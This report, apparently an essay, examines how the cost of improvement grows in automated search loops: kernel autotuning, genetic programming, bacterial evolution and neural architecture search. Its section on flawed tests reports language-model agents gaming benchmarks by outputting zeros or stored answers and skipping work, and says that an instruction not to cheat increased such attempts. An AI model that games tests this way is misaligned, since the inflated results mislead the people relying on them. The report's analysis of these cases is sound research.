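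To match AutoTVM's results on an Intel processor, Ansor needed 496 measurements instead of 6,220 for the language model BERT, and 6,403 instead of 21,220 for the image classifier ResNet-50. Both systems had a cost model, so it doesn't explain the whole saving. Ansor also had a larger search space and a scheduler that estimates how much another batch of trials would improve each kernel. The scheduler moves on when a kernel stops improving, whereas AutoTVM gave every kernel a fixed number of trials, including those with little room to improve.

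Data from earlier tuning also helps. Chen and colleagues made AutoTVM's searches 2 to 10 times faster by starting from a cost model trained on other kernels. *Toward Compiler World Models* (2026) trains a model to predict how the compiler's steps change a program, and reports that this substantially reduces the cost of tuning. But old data doesn't always transfer. In a comparison on BERT in *TCL* (2026), two tuners that collected data during tuning did better than one trained on a large existing dataset.

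Some estimates need no training data. *Unleashing the Power of Equality Saturation for Tensor Program Superoptimization* (2026) ranks candidates by a roofline-style estimate of their best possible speed and measures only those near the top. All these methods reduce the work needed to reach a given speed, but none raises the maximum speed the hardware allows.

### New hardware restarts the curve

A new chip raises the limit on speed and makes code tuned for the old chip inefficient. Suppose a kernel uses 80 per cent of the old chip's peak rate and runs no faster on a new chip with twice that peak. It then uses 40 per cent of the new peak and could become two and a half times as fast.

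The history of FlashAttention follows this pattern. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) reports that the third version suited NVIDIA's Hopper chips and the fourth suited their successor, Blackwell. Blackwell doubled the rate of matrix multiplication, but the units that compute exponentials and the on-chip memory improved less and became the bottleneck. The developers therefore redesigned the kernel and replaced many of the hardware's exponential calculations with polynomial approximations.

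Starting again on new hardware can take months of manual work, as it did for FlashAttention-4 and the rival kernel in NVIDIA's cuDNN library, and no tuner's budget includes the cost of designing the chip. Hari and colleagues note that important new hardware features arrive every year or two, and that many developers may not finish tuning for one generation before the next appears. Some kernels may therefore never reach the stage where further gains take the most work.

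### Language models as proposers

Language models can write whole kernels instead of choosing values for listed settings. Hari's team gave three OpenAI models 40 attempts at each of their 59 problems. In each attempt, the agent wrote a kernel, compiled it, checked its output and timed it. Some agents wrote low-level GPU code, while others used μCUTLASS, a compact language that hides most of the low-level detail. Some of the μCUTLASS agents also received an estimate of the hardware limit to guide the search. The table shows average speed relative to PyTorch after 40 attempts.

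| Model | Low-level code | μCUTLASS | μCUTLASS and hardware limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.40 | 1.27 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 1.69 | 2.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.04 | 2.85 | 2.79 |

Better tools improved the weaker models' curves as much as switching to a better model did. GPT-5-mini with both tools outperformed GPT-5 without them, although GPT-5's tokens cost five times as much.

Most of the gains came early. With both aids, GPT-5-mini at least doubled the speed on 36 per cent of problems, a plateau it reached within the first 10 attempts. GPT-5.2 levelled off within the first few attempts when it used μCUTLASS. Hari and colleagues then replayed the logs to see what stopping early would have lost. One rule stopped work on a problem once its kernel beat PyTorch and had either come within 25 per cent of the hardware limit or gone 16 attempts without improving. For GPT-5.2 with both aids,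 this would have saved 33 per cent of the tokens and reduced the average speed-up from 2.65 to 2.55. Per token, the skipped attempts had produced roughly a twelfth of the percentage gain of the others.

Those plateaus were well below the best speedup the runs achieved together. Choosing the fastest kernel for each problem from all the runs gave the average speedup of 3.91, against 2.85 for the best single setup. But the three models and six setups together made at least 720 attempts per problem, so the 37 per cent improvement took at least 18 times as many attempts.

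In a longer run of seven days, the AVO agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions, or one for every 12 or 13 ideas. Some of those versions only matched the previous best, so the number of ideas per accepted change was higher. Speed rose in jumps separated by plateaus, and the five largest gains came at versions 8, 13, 20, 30 and 33. On one form of attention, version 20 raised speed by 8.1 per cent, version 30 by 1.1 per cent and version 33 by 2.1 per cent.

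The same agent's gains depended heavily on how much work others had already done. In a week on attention, it produced a kernel up to 3.5 per cent faster than cuDNN's. In a week on GatedDeltaNet, a more recent alternative to attention, it produced one up to 4.1 times as fast as an expert-written library. The agent's own earlier work could also make later gains faster to achieve. Chen and colleagues had it adapt its attention kernel to a related operation in about 30 minutes, and the result beat cuDNN by up to 7 per cent.

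Evidence on whether language models need fewer trials than older tuners is mixed. In *REASONING COMPILER* (2025), a search guided by a language model doubled the speed of one attention layer in 36 samples, while TVM's evolutionary search needed more than 600. On another layer, the guided search needed 36 samples and TVM's needed only 72. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) gave a language model and Optuna, a conventional tuner, 50 trials each to choose settings for fixed code. Optuna's best matrix-multiplication kernels took 1.49 milliseconds on average, and the language model's took 1.62. The model concentrated on a narrow range of settings and never tried a value above 132 for one of the tile sizes.

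A language model may therefore make good progress at first but stop improving early. *ECCO* (2026) found that a language model choosing compiler optimisations levelled off at a gain of about 19.4 per cent, but reached 24.4 per cent when combined with a conventional combinatorial search. *How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026) points out that the proposer in most such loops also stays fixed. It instead trains a small language model on the results of earlier searches.

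### Speed-ups that came from flawed tests

Some of the fastest kernels skipped computation they were supposed to perform. One problem in KernelBench, the benchmark that Hari's team used, multiplies matrices and reduces each row to its largest value. It then subtracts the average of that single value, which always leaves zero, and applies a function that turns zero into zero. Language models often exploited this by writing kernels that output zeros without multiplying anything. The team excluded the problem but found similar shortcuts in others, such as returning a stored answer or skipping a step.

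Without its filters, the team would have reported a speed-up of 5.34 instead of 2.85 for GPT-5.2 with μCUTLASS. GPT-5.2 often produced stored or constant answers, while the weaker models rarely did. In *SOL-ExecBench*, which used a separate set of 235 problems, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) flagged 14.5 per cent of an agent's submissions for gaming the test.

Such shortcuts distort a cost curve. The exploit first appears as a large accepted change that took little effort. It then sets a score that no legitimate kernel can beat, so every later legitimate trial counts as a failure. Hari and colleagues found that agents that had discovered a shortcut tended to keep it in later attempts.

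Comparing a kernel's speed with the hardware limit detects some of these cases, because a kernel that runs much faster than the limit has almost certainly skipped work. Most gamed kernels weren't fast enough to trigger that check, so the team also had a language model review the code. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) uses hidden tests with four kinds of input and compares kernels with a faster PyTorch baseline. Telling the agent not to cheat was less reliable. When Hari's team added that instruction for GPT-5-mini with μCUTLASS, the number of gamed attempts rose from 50 to 95.

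## What has happened to costs in genetic programming?

Autotuners usually stop after about a thousand trials, but researchers in genetic programming have run some loops for a million generations, far longer than any practical budget allows. Their records therefore show what happens to costs late in a search.

Genetic programming breeds programs by trial and error. It starts with a population of random programs and repeats four steps:

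1. The evaluator runs every program on a fixed set of test cases and scores it.
2. The loop chooses parents. A common method draws seven programs at random and takes the best of them.
3. Crossover makes a child by replacing a random piece of one parent with a random piece of another. Mutation may also change an instruction at random.
4. The children replace the old population.

Each child and its test make up one trial. Many of these programs are trees in which each node is an operation or an input. In the tree for x × (x − 1), multiplication is the root, with x on one branch and the subtraction on the other.

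### What happens over a million generations

William Langdon, a computer scientist at University College London, has run several of the longest experiments. In his *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017), the task was to reproduce a small logic circuit with 64 possible inputs. In a typical run, all 500 programs gave the right output for all 64 inputs by generation 312, so no later trial could improve the score.

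A task with a continuous score gave a different result. In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) evolved formulas to match the curve x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points. Ten runs with 4,000 programs each typically made more than a thousand improvements over several thousand generations. Improvements became rarer but usually continued until near the end of a run.

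A run with 1,000 improvements in 5,000 generations would use 20 million trials, an average of 20,000 per improvement. Independent random draws would set only about 17 records in that many trials, so building on earlier gains made improvements far more frequent. But the gains kept shrinking, and most runs ended with an average error below 0.0001. The curve exactly equals x·x·(x−1)·(x−1)·(x+1)·(x+1), which fits in a tree of 27 nodes if x/x stands for 1, but the runs refined approximations in trees that grew to 15 million nodes.

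That growth increased the computation needed for each trial, because a full test evaluates every node. Between generations 10 and 1,000, tree size grew roughly in proportion to the generation number raised to a power between 1.1 and 1.9, depending on the run. A trial at generation 1,000 therefore took about 13 to 79 times as much computation as one at generation 100. Even if improvements had kept arriving at the same rate, each would have required that much more computation.

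All ten runs stopped because a tree reached the size limit, not because improvements had run out. In eleven longer runs with only 48 programs each, the largest trees had almost 400 million nodes. Seven of these runs ended when the computer ran out of memory, and the other four reached a million generations.

Faster testing has offset part of this cost. In *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2022) used incremental evaluation, which recomputes only what a change affects. Effective speed rose to 1.1 trillion operations per second, about eight times that of the 2019 system. But the largest programs also grew fivefold, to over two billion instructions.

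Late improvements also occur on harder tasks. In *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2026) evolved programs to predict a chaotic time series. The programs, which were lists of instructions rather than trees, reached four million instructions over 100,000 generations. The runs typically still produced hundreds of improvements in their later stages.

### Bloat

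Bloat is growth in program size without a matching gain in score. It can happen because useless code protects useful code from random edits. If 100 of a program's 200 instructions matter, half of all random edits change one that matters. If the program grows to 10,000 instructions but still only the same 100 matter, one edit in 100 does. The longer program's children are therefore more likely to keep its score, so selection favours it.

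*The Struggle for Existence* (2023) describes a direct test of this explanation. Longer programs drove out a short one with the same working code when each program could mutate only once per generation. When every instruction had its own chance of mutating, extra length no longer protected the working code, and long programs lost their advantage.

The protection also makes improvements harder to find, since an edit to useless code can't raise the score. In one of Langdon's logic programs, only 111 of 15,495 instructions could affect the output, so a random edit had about a 1 in 140 chance of touching one. By generation 4,000 of that run, the largest program had 328,723 instructions, but the code that affected the output of any program in the population occupied only 721 positions.

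Langdon suggests that bloat eventually limits itself. Programs grow only while selection is removing damaged children, which tend to come from shorter parents. In a population of 500 programs, each with about 500 useful instructions, random edits hit useful code only about once per generation, or once in about 500 trials, when programs reach 250,000 instructions. Beyond that size, selection has almost nothing to remove, and program length drifts up and down.

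The predicted limit of about 25,000 instructions was roughly right in ten runs with 50 programs each, where the median of the average program sizes was 42,507. But individual programs temporarily grew to as many as 115 million instructions.

### Changes that never reach the output

An edit can also make no difference because its effect is lost before it reaches the program's output. This is called failed disruption propagation in Langdon's later work. For example, an AND operation outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so if one input is 0, changing the other doesn't change the result.

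Suppose the other input is 0 half the time, independently at each level of the tree. A change that flips a value in all 64 test cases then flips 32 of them one level up, 16 two levels up and only one after six levels. After 16 levels, the chance that any test case changes is at most about one in 1,000. Evolved trees are much deeper, with a depth of roughly √(2π × size), or about 2,500 levels for a tree of a million nodes.

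Large parts of these trees therefore produce the same output whatever happens beneath them. In the logic runs, over the 500 generations after the population first reached the maximum score, 99.6 per cent of children differed from their parent only in code beneath one of these constant parts. Further improvement was impossible by then, so the figure shows how well evolution had protected the programs from the effects of changes, not how much effort an improvement took.

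The runs with a continuous score provide better evidence on cost. Langdon and Banzhaf found that improvement continued for up to a million generations but was limited by nesting depth. They argue that deeply nested programs disperse information, which makes them harder to improve further. In the time-series programs, by contrast, almost every instruction moved information around without losing it, yet long programs still typically withstood random edits.

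Both mechanisms waste the most trials when the proposer edits at random. A proposer that understands the program can avoid dead code and make several related changes together. In *Evolution through Large Models*, a 2022 paper that used language models to write mutations, random mutation's success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs it had to fix at once, and it never fixed five at once.

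### The price of an automatic bug fix

GenProg, a system that evolves patches for faulty programs, lets us calculate costs in dollars. It deletes, inserts or replaces statements, taking any new code from elsewhere in the same program. It evaluates patches with the program's test suite, which includes at least one test that fails because of the bug. In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues tried it on 105 bugs in eight open-source programs. They ran ten searches for each bug on rented computers, each with 40 patches per generation and at most ten generations.

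They reported fixing 55 bugs for $403, or $7.32 each. Their figures for each program imply that they spent about $376 on the 50 bugs they didn't fix and only about $24 on the 55 reported fixes, or 44 cents each.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) then checked the 414 patches that GenProg had produced. Only 110 gave the right output on the original tests, and only 5 were correct, fixing two bugs between them. The main problem was the evaluator. For one program, libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the software exited without reporting an error.

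The cost per fix depends heavily on what counts as a fix. The searches cost $403 when each stopped at its first accepted patch, and $502 when all of them ran to the end.

| What counts as a fix | Bugs fixed | Cost per bug, stopping early | Cost per bug, running to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg accepted a patch | 55 | $7 | $9 |
| A patch gave the right output on the original tests | 18 | $22 | $28 |
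| A patch was correct | 2 | $202 | $251 |

The $202 figure assumes that the first patch GenProg found for each of the two bugs was correct. Neither total includes the work of checking which patches are correct. If a developer spent half an hour reviewing each of the 55 reported fixes at $60 an hour, the reviews would cost $1,650, bringing the combined cost of computing and review to about $1,000 per correct fix.

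Counting patches instead of bugs would make the marginal cost seem to fall. Running all searches to the end cost an extra $99 and raised the number of distinct patches from about 55 to 318, or 38 cents for each additional patch. But the extra patches were mostly variations on earlier ones and fixed no additional bugs.

Many of the incorrect patches passed by removing the feature that the test exercised. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 patches with the right test output were equivalent to a single deletion or an early exit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) gives another example, in which GenProg's repair made a sorting program always return an empty list. This passed the test because an empty list is never out of order.

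Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the known errors, and repeated the searches that had produced incorrect patches. GenProg found 13 new patches for two bugs, all incorrect. After the team added tests for those errors too, GenProg found no patches.

One likely reason is that GenProg's search space rarely contained the correct change. The search space of another repair system, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only 3 of those patches were also in GenProg's. The score also gave little guidance because most bugs caused only one test to fail, so a nearly correct patch usually scored no better than the unpatched program.

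More computation would probably not have helped much. Le Goues and colleagues note that adding generations had little effect in earlier work, while their new way of representing and combining patches raised the success rate by 68 per cent on a set of older benchmarks. Prophet, a later system that learned from human patches, correctly fixed 14 of the 105 bugs, seven times as many as GenProg.

Language models have since replaced genetic search in much of this field. In 2025 the strongest agents passed the tests on more than 70 per cent of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects. Weak tests remain a problem for code-writing agents, as with the GPU kernels that skipped work in 2026. Even when the cost per passing patch is low, the cost per correct patch can therefore be much higher.

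### Bacteria and the question of a ceiling

Langdon modelled his long runs on an experiment with bacteria. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. Each day, researchers move one per cent of each population into fresh medium, where it grows back over about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations so they can revive old bacteria and measure how quickly newer ones outgrow them.

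Fitness gains slowed sharply, which could mean that the bacteria were approaching a limit. In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues compared two curves for the first 50,000 generations. With w as fitness relative to the ancestor and t as the number of generations, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give them as

hyperbolic curve: w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4,431)

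power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

The hyperbolic curve has a ceiling at 1.70 times the ancestor's fitness, while the power law has none. The formulas imply the following marginal costs, in generations per further 1 per cent gain:

| Generations already completed | Power law | Hyperbolic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 132 | 109 |
| 10,000 | 1,130 | 1,070 |
| 50,000 | 5,540 | 22,000 |

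The two curves give almost the same cost at generation 10,000, but the costs differ fourfold at generation 50,000. Early data can therefore fit both a search with a ceiling and one without.

Lenski's team tested the curves on later generations, using more than 1,100 competitions between bacteria. Fitness rose by 5.1 per cent from generation 40,000 to 60,000. The power law had predicted 3.9 per cent and the hyperbolic curve 1.3 per cent. At the observed rate, each 1 per cent gain took about 4,000 generations, or roughly 20 months of daily transfers.

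A recent reanalysis by Fink and Manhart (2026), *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, also narrowly favours the power law, which explained 70.1 per cent of the variation in the original measurements, against 68.2 per cent for the hyperbolic curve. The power law also fitted better when they measured fitness per daily cycle instead of per generation. The successful forecast for later generations is stronger evidence than this difference in fit, though it can't rule out a ceiling much higher than 1.70.

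Even without a ceiling, improvement becomes extremely slow. Late in the power law, doubling the number of generations raises fitness by only 6.8 per cent, and doubling fitness takes about 1,500 times as many generations. The model of interdependent design parts also produced a power law, but bacteria slow down for different reasons. Lineages with different useful mutations compete and hold back each other's spread, and a given mutation tends to help a fitter bacterium less. Lenski and colleagues report that a model with these two effects reproduces the power law.

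The experiment supports only the narrow conclusion that slowing gains alone don't prove an improvement loop is near its ceiling. It can't show that software has no ceiling, since Langdon's logic programs reached theirs within a few hundred generations. The exponent of 0.095 also doesn't apply to other searches. Fitness here measures success in competition, and *The stagnation paradox* stresses that a fitter strain need not grow faster than its ancestor when each grows alone. Each generation of bacteria takes about the same work, whereas trials in genetic programming needed more computation as programs grew.

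The populations also differ in ways that matter for cost. One evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the medium that the others can't use, which gave it a food source that ordinary refinements had not provided. Another had both the lowest fitness and the smallest later gain of the nine populations in the 2015 study, which suggests that its earlier mutations had left it with few ways to improve.

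Three of those nine had also evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than normal. These three were the fittest of the nine, but between generations 40,000 and 60,000 they gained an average of 5.9 per cent, against 4.7 per cent for the other six. A hundredfold increase in random changes, many of them harmful, made late progress only about a quarter faster.

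## What has happened to costs in neural architecture search?

Testing a candidate takes a few seconds in program autotuning, but in neural architecture search it means training a neural network, which originally took more than a day of GPU time. Researchers have since made these trials take thousands of times less compute, so the field's history shows how much improvement is possible when trials need little compute.

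A neural network's architecture is the number of layers it has, the operation each layer performs and how the layers connect. A search program designs architectures, trains a network with each one, measures its accuracy on data kept out of training, and keeps the best. Its developers decide in advance the set of architectures it can try, called the search space.

### From 22,400 GPU-days to less than one

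*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used a small neural network as the proposer. It wrote each layout as a series of choices, such as the size and number of filters in each layer. The loop trained a network with that layout to classify the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. If the network did well, the loop adjusted the proposer to make similar choices more likely. After 12,800 trials and some final tuning, the best network misclassified 3.65 per cent of test images, 0.09 percentage points less than the best similar network designed by people.

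Zoph and Le's search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, according to *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017). That is 22,400 GPU-days, or 42 GPU-hours per trial. The newer search, described in the same paper, used 500 GPUs for four days. It designed only a cell, a small block of layers that the researchers then stacked to make a full network. They estimated that the new method was seven times as efficient, after allowing for faster GPUs. The resulting network, NASNet-A, was slightly more accurate than Zoph and Le's and had less than a tenth as many weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

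*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) replaced the trained proposer with an evolutionary one that mutates good layouts and discards the oldest. On equal hardware, the evolutionary proposer found good networks sooner than the trained one, especially early in the search. But finding its network, AmoebaNet-A, still took 3,150 GPU-days, according to a comparison in *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (2021).

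Two other methods from 2018 needed about a day or less on one GPU. ENAS, introduced in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018), took about 10 hours, according to the survey *AutoML* (2019). *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) took one GPU-day, according to *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019), which lists its own method at a sixth of that.

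The table shows CIFAR-10 errors with and without cutout, a technique that blanks out a patch of each training image. The GPU models differ, so the costs are only roughly comparable.

| Search | GPU-days | Error without cutout | Error with cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 22,400 | 3.65% | – |
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 3.41% | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-A | 3,150 | 3.34% | – |
| ENAS | 0.4 | 3.54% | 2.89% |
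| DARTS | 1 | – | 2.76% |

Pham and colleagues estimate that ENAS reduced search compute by a factor of 1,000, and the table implies a factor of nearly 5,000 relative to NASNet-A. But the searches that used less compute only roughly matched the accuracy of those that used more. Adding Cutout, which requires no search, lowered NASNet-A's error by 0.76 percentage points, about three times the improvement from Zoph and Le's network to NASNet-A.

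### How weight sharing works

Earlier searches threw away a network's weights after each trial and trained the next network from scratch. ENAS reuses them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Neural Architecture Search* (2020) explains that it treats every candidate as part of one large network. The search then works like this:

1. The large network contains every operation that any layer could perform, each with its own weights.
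2. The proposer picks a layout, which switches on some of these operations and leaves the rest off.
3. The loop trains the active operations briefly, and so updates only their weights.
4. The next layout inherits the current weights of any operations it uses.
5. To compare layouts, the evaluator runs each one on validation data with its inherited weights, without further training.
6. The loop retrains the winning layout from scratch.

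Suppose that training a network takes 10 GPU-hours and scoring a trained one takes 5 seconds. Testing 1,000 layouts separately would take about 10,000 GPU-hours. If the shared network also trains in 10 GPU-hours, testing them all takes about 11.4 GPU-hours. The GPU time per layout falls from about 10 hours to 41 seconds, a factor of nearly 900, because all the layouts share one training run.

DARTS computes a blend of all the possible operations at each connection instead of sampling layouts one by one. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) describes how the search alternates between adjusting the weights on training data and adjusting the proportions of the blend on validation data. At the end, the search keeps the operations with the largest proportions.

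These methods reduce the compute needed to test a candidate, but they make the test less accurate and don't improve the typical candidate. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that shared weights have to serve many layouts at once, which prevents any single layout from reaching its best performance. A good layout can therefore score badly because its inherited weights suit other layouts. If the loop picks the wrong winner as a result, the number of trials per real improvement rises, even though each trial takes less compute.

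### Random layouts do almost as well

Zoph and colleagues had already found that random search in NASNet's search space was only slightly worse than their trained proposer. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) made random search a proper baseline by combining it with weight sharing. With the same search compute as DARTS, this method reached 97.15 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. DARTS had reported 97.24 per cent, and a later reproduction of its network also gave 97.15. Li and Talwalkar also found that most papers reported only the best network, apparently from a single search, and that none of the published searches they examined was exactly reproducible.

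In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) used an even simpler baseline: they ran each search ten times and compared its winners with ten layouts drawn at random. The random layouts averaged 96.48 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The search methods ENAS, DARTS and NAO did 0.14 to 0.38 points better, while BayesNAS did 0.49 points worse. On a language task, the random layouts beat DARTS and NAO on average and included the best single network.

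*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) compared eight search methods on five datasets and found that many struggled to beat the average random layout. Training tricks affected accuracy more than the choice of layout did. In the popular DARTS search space, layouts had such similar accuracies that changing the random seed changed their ranking. The hand-designed overall structure also mattered more than the operations the search selected.

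These results show that much of the accuracy came from the people who designed the search space and the training procedure, whose work the GPU-day figures leave out. The search itself may have added only a few tenths of a point. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, a 2026 survey, still describes random search as often matching or beating structured methods on a fixed budget.

Random layouts could do well because every layout in these spaces is good, or because the searches miss much better ones. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing the accuracy of every layout.

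### A search space with every answer known

In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained networks with each of the roughly 423,000 distinct layouts in a small search space, three times at each of four training lengths. This took more than 100 years of computation on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Researchers can now simulate a search by looking up each result. They can also calculate the search's regret, the gap between the accuracy of the layout it found and that of the best layout, which is 94.32 per cent accurate.

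The table shows that random search needs far more trials per point of accuracy as results improve. By Yu and colleagues' figures, a single random layout averages 90.93 per cent. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports an average of 93.66 per cent for the best of 2,000 random layouts and puts the best possible choice at 94.18. Those 2,000 trials gain 2.7 points, or about 730 trials per point. Only 12 layouts are statistically tied for first place, so finding one takes about 33,000 random trials on average. The last half-point therefore takes about 60,000 trials per point, or 80 times as many. Even then, the layout might not get the top score in the search, because training results vary from run to run.

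Better search methods reduce the compute needed for each improvement but do not stop it from rising. Ying and colleagues ran seven methods 500 times each, with a limit of 10 million TPU-seconds per run, enough to train about 5,000 networks. The best three, including Real and colleagues' evolutionary method, overtook random search after about 25 networks. They reached random search's final accuracy in about a fifth of the time and continued to improve. The final regrets of individual runs differed by about a factor of ten, so a single best-so-far curve is a poor guide to the compute typically needed.

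Evolutionary search has an advantage here because similar layouts tend to perform similarly, as on the smoother landscapes in the theory of adaptive walks. This holds for layouts up to about six edits apart, and 35 per cent of the search space lies within six edits of a top layout. A search that builds on its gains therefore has a good chance of starting close enough to a top layout to reach it.

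One group of methods tries to save time by training most candidates for only 4, 12 or 36 passes through the data instead of 108. This didn't produce the usual savings, and Ying and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the weak match between early and final rankings.

Yu and colleagues used the same data to test weight sharing. The rank correlation between shared-weight scores and true accuracy was 0.195, so the scores ranked about 60 per cent of pairs of networks correctly, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In a small space of language networks, the correlation was almost zero. An earlier study found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10, but it trained the shared weights differently and checked only a small sample of layouts.

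Poor rankings led to poor choices:

| Search | Average accuracy of its choice | Best rank in ten searches | Chance of beating the best of ten random layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS with weight sharing | 91.83% | 96,939 | 7% |
| ENAS with true accuracies | 93.54% | 4,610 | 90% |
| NAO with weight sharing | 92.59% | 19,552 | 62% |
| NAO with true accuracies | 93.08% | 3,543 | 92% |

So the search space contained much better layouts, and the searches missed them partly because of weight sharing. With accurate scores, ENAS's choices beat the average layout by 2.6 points instead of 0.9. Methods without weight sharing also did best in *NAS-Bench-201* (2020), which compared ten algorithms on 15,625 layouts.

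The table, however, leaves out the training needed to get accurate scores. Yu's team looked the scores up, but a real search would have to train every network it tested. A random search that trained about 63 networks would have an even chance of matching the best of the ten accurate ENAS searches, so those ten searches were worth running only if they needed fewer trained networks than that in total.

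### ASI-Arch and its straight line

In July 2025, ASI-Arch seemed to show that each new discovery need not take more computation than the last. The system, described in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used language models to design linear attention, a family of alternatives to standard attention whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. One component writes a new design in code, a second trains and tests it, and a third records the lessons for later attempts. The first version of the paper reported 106 new state-of-the-art architectures (105 in the revised version) from 1,773 experiments and about 20,000 GPU-hours. It described the steady rise in discoveries with computation as a scaling law for scientific discovery.

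Each discovery took an average of 17 experiments, or about 190 GPU-hours. The cumulative number of discoveries rose in nearly a straight line, so the compute needed per discovery stayed roughly constant.

To advance, a design had to beat DeltaNet, an existing human design, rather than the best design found so far. Most "discoveries" were therefore not accepted changes. If a fixed share of candidates clears a fixed threshold, the number of discoveries rises linearly with the number of candidates, even if the designs don't get better.

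DeltaNet was also easy to beat. Of the 1,773 designs, 1,350 beat it in the first round, which used models with 20 million weights. Xu and colleagues then chose about 150 for testing at 340 million weights, and 105 passed. That total of 105 therefore depends partly on how many designs they chose to test. If each design had needed to beat the best score so far, 1,773 independent random draws would have set only about eight records.

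An early critic agreed that ASI-Arch was useful for automating experiments but rejected the idea of a universal law of discovery. The revised abstract no longer mentions a scaling law, but the paper still concludes there is "no saturation in sight".

However, the average score of the loop's 50 best designs rose sharply over the first 400 experiments and slowed after about 900. Xu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the scoring formula, which compresses large gains, and report that training loss and benchmark results continued to improve. This explanation is reasonable, but continued improvement doesn't establish that the cost per unit of gain stayed constant. A third of the score also came from a language model's judgement of each design, and that judgement had more influence as the measured gains flattened.

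The formula also excluded any design whose training loss was more than 10 per cent below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the design had access to the text it was supposed to predict. This guards against the sort of cheating that inflated GPU kernel speeds, but it would also reject a real improvement of that size.

Tests on larger models confirmed some of the gains. With 1.3 billion weights, the best of five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points across 14 benchmarks, while Mamba2, a strong human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34. Another finalist beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points. All five finalists also trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and used at least 40 per cent more memory, so their advantage would shrink or disappear given equal GPU time.

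Small tests again predicted results at larger sizes poorly. The design with the highest benchmark score at 20 million weights beat Gated DeltaNet, a later version of DeltaNet, by 4.1 points at that size but by only 1.3 at 340 million. The best design at 340 million had led by only 0.4 points at 20 million. The order of the two human designs also reversed with size, as Gated DeltaNet beat DeltaNet at 340 million weights but lost to it at 1.3 billion.

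### Architecture search by AI agents in 2026

Later ASI-Arch runs, which used the newer language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, provide better evidence on cost because they track the best score, out of a maximum of 3. In one run, the agents used a library of ideas that people had compiled from research papers. In another, GPT-5.5 had compiled the library.

| Designs tested | Best score, human-compiled library | Best score, AI-compiled library |
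|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 40 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 60 | 2.35 | 2.45 |
| 80 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| 120 | 2.52 | 2.55 |

Neither curve looks straight. The first run made no progress between its 20th and 100th designs, which would happen one time in five even if every design were an independent random draw. A repeat of that run ended at 2.43 instead of 2.52, so luck matters too much for two or three short runs to establish a trend.

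The number of attempts needed to produce a valid network depended on the loop's design. Given the same language model and 120 attempts each, ASI-Arch produced valid networks in 37 per cent of attempts, against 8 per cent for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolution program. ASI-Arch's lowest training loss was 6.4 per cent below DeltaNet's, compared with 0.9 per cent for OpenEvolve. Even ASI-Arch needed about 2.7 attempts per valid network, and a count of completed experiments leaves out the failed attempts.

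Other recent systems use language models to change the search space. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a starting network and a set of possible variations, which a conventional algorithm then searches. This automates the design of the search space, which the random baselines had shown to be important. In *EvoTreeNAD* (2026), a language model writes complete networks without a predefined search space or starting network, and revises them using the history of their ancestors. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) applies teams of agents to the same family of designs as ASI-Arch.

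Removing the fixed list of layouts removes one limit on the search, but the proposer's range of ideas may become the next. ASI-Arch also had no fixed list. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of each component in the 105 successful designs. The model attributed 49 per cent of the components to published research, 45 per cent to lessons from earlier experiments and under 7 per cent to original ideas.

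## How do returns scale when language models write the changes?

Code evolution keeps the populations and selection of genetic programming but replaces the random edits with ones written by a language model, which can read the program first. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of trials behind its best-known results fell from about a million to 150. These counts are a poor measure of the change in cost because they come from different problems and leave out much of the spending.

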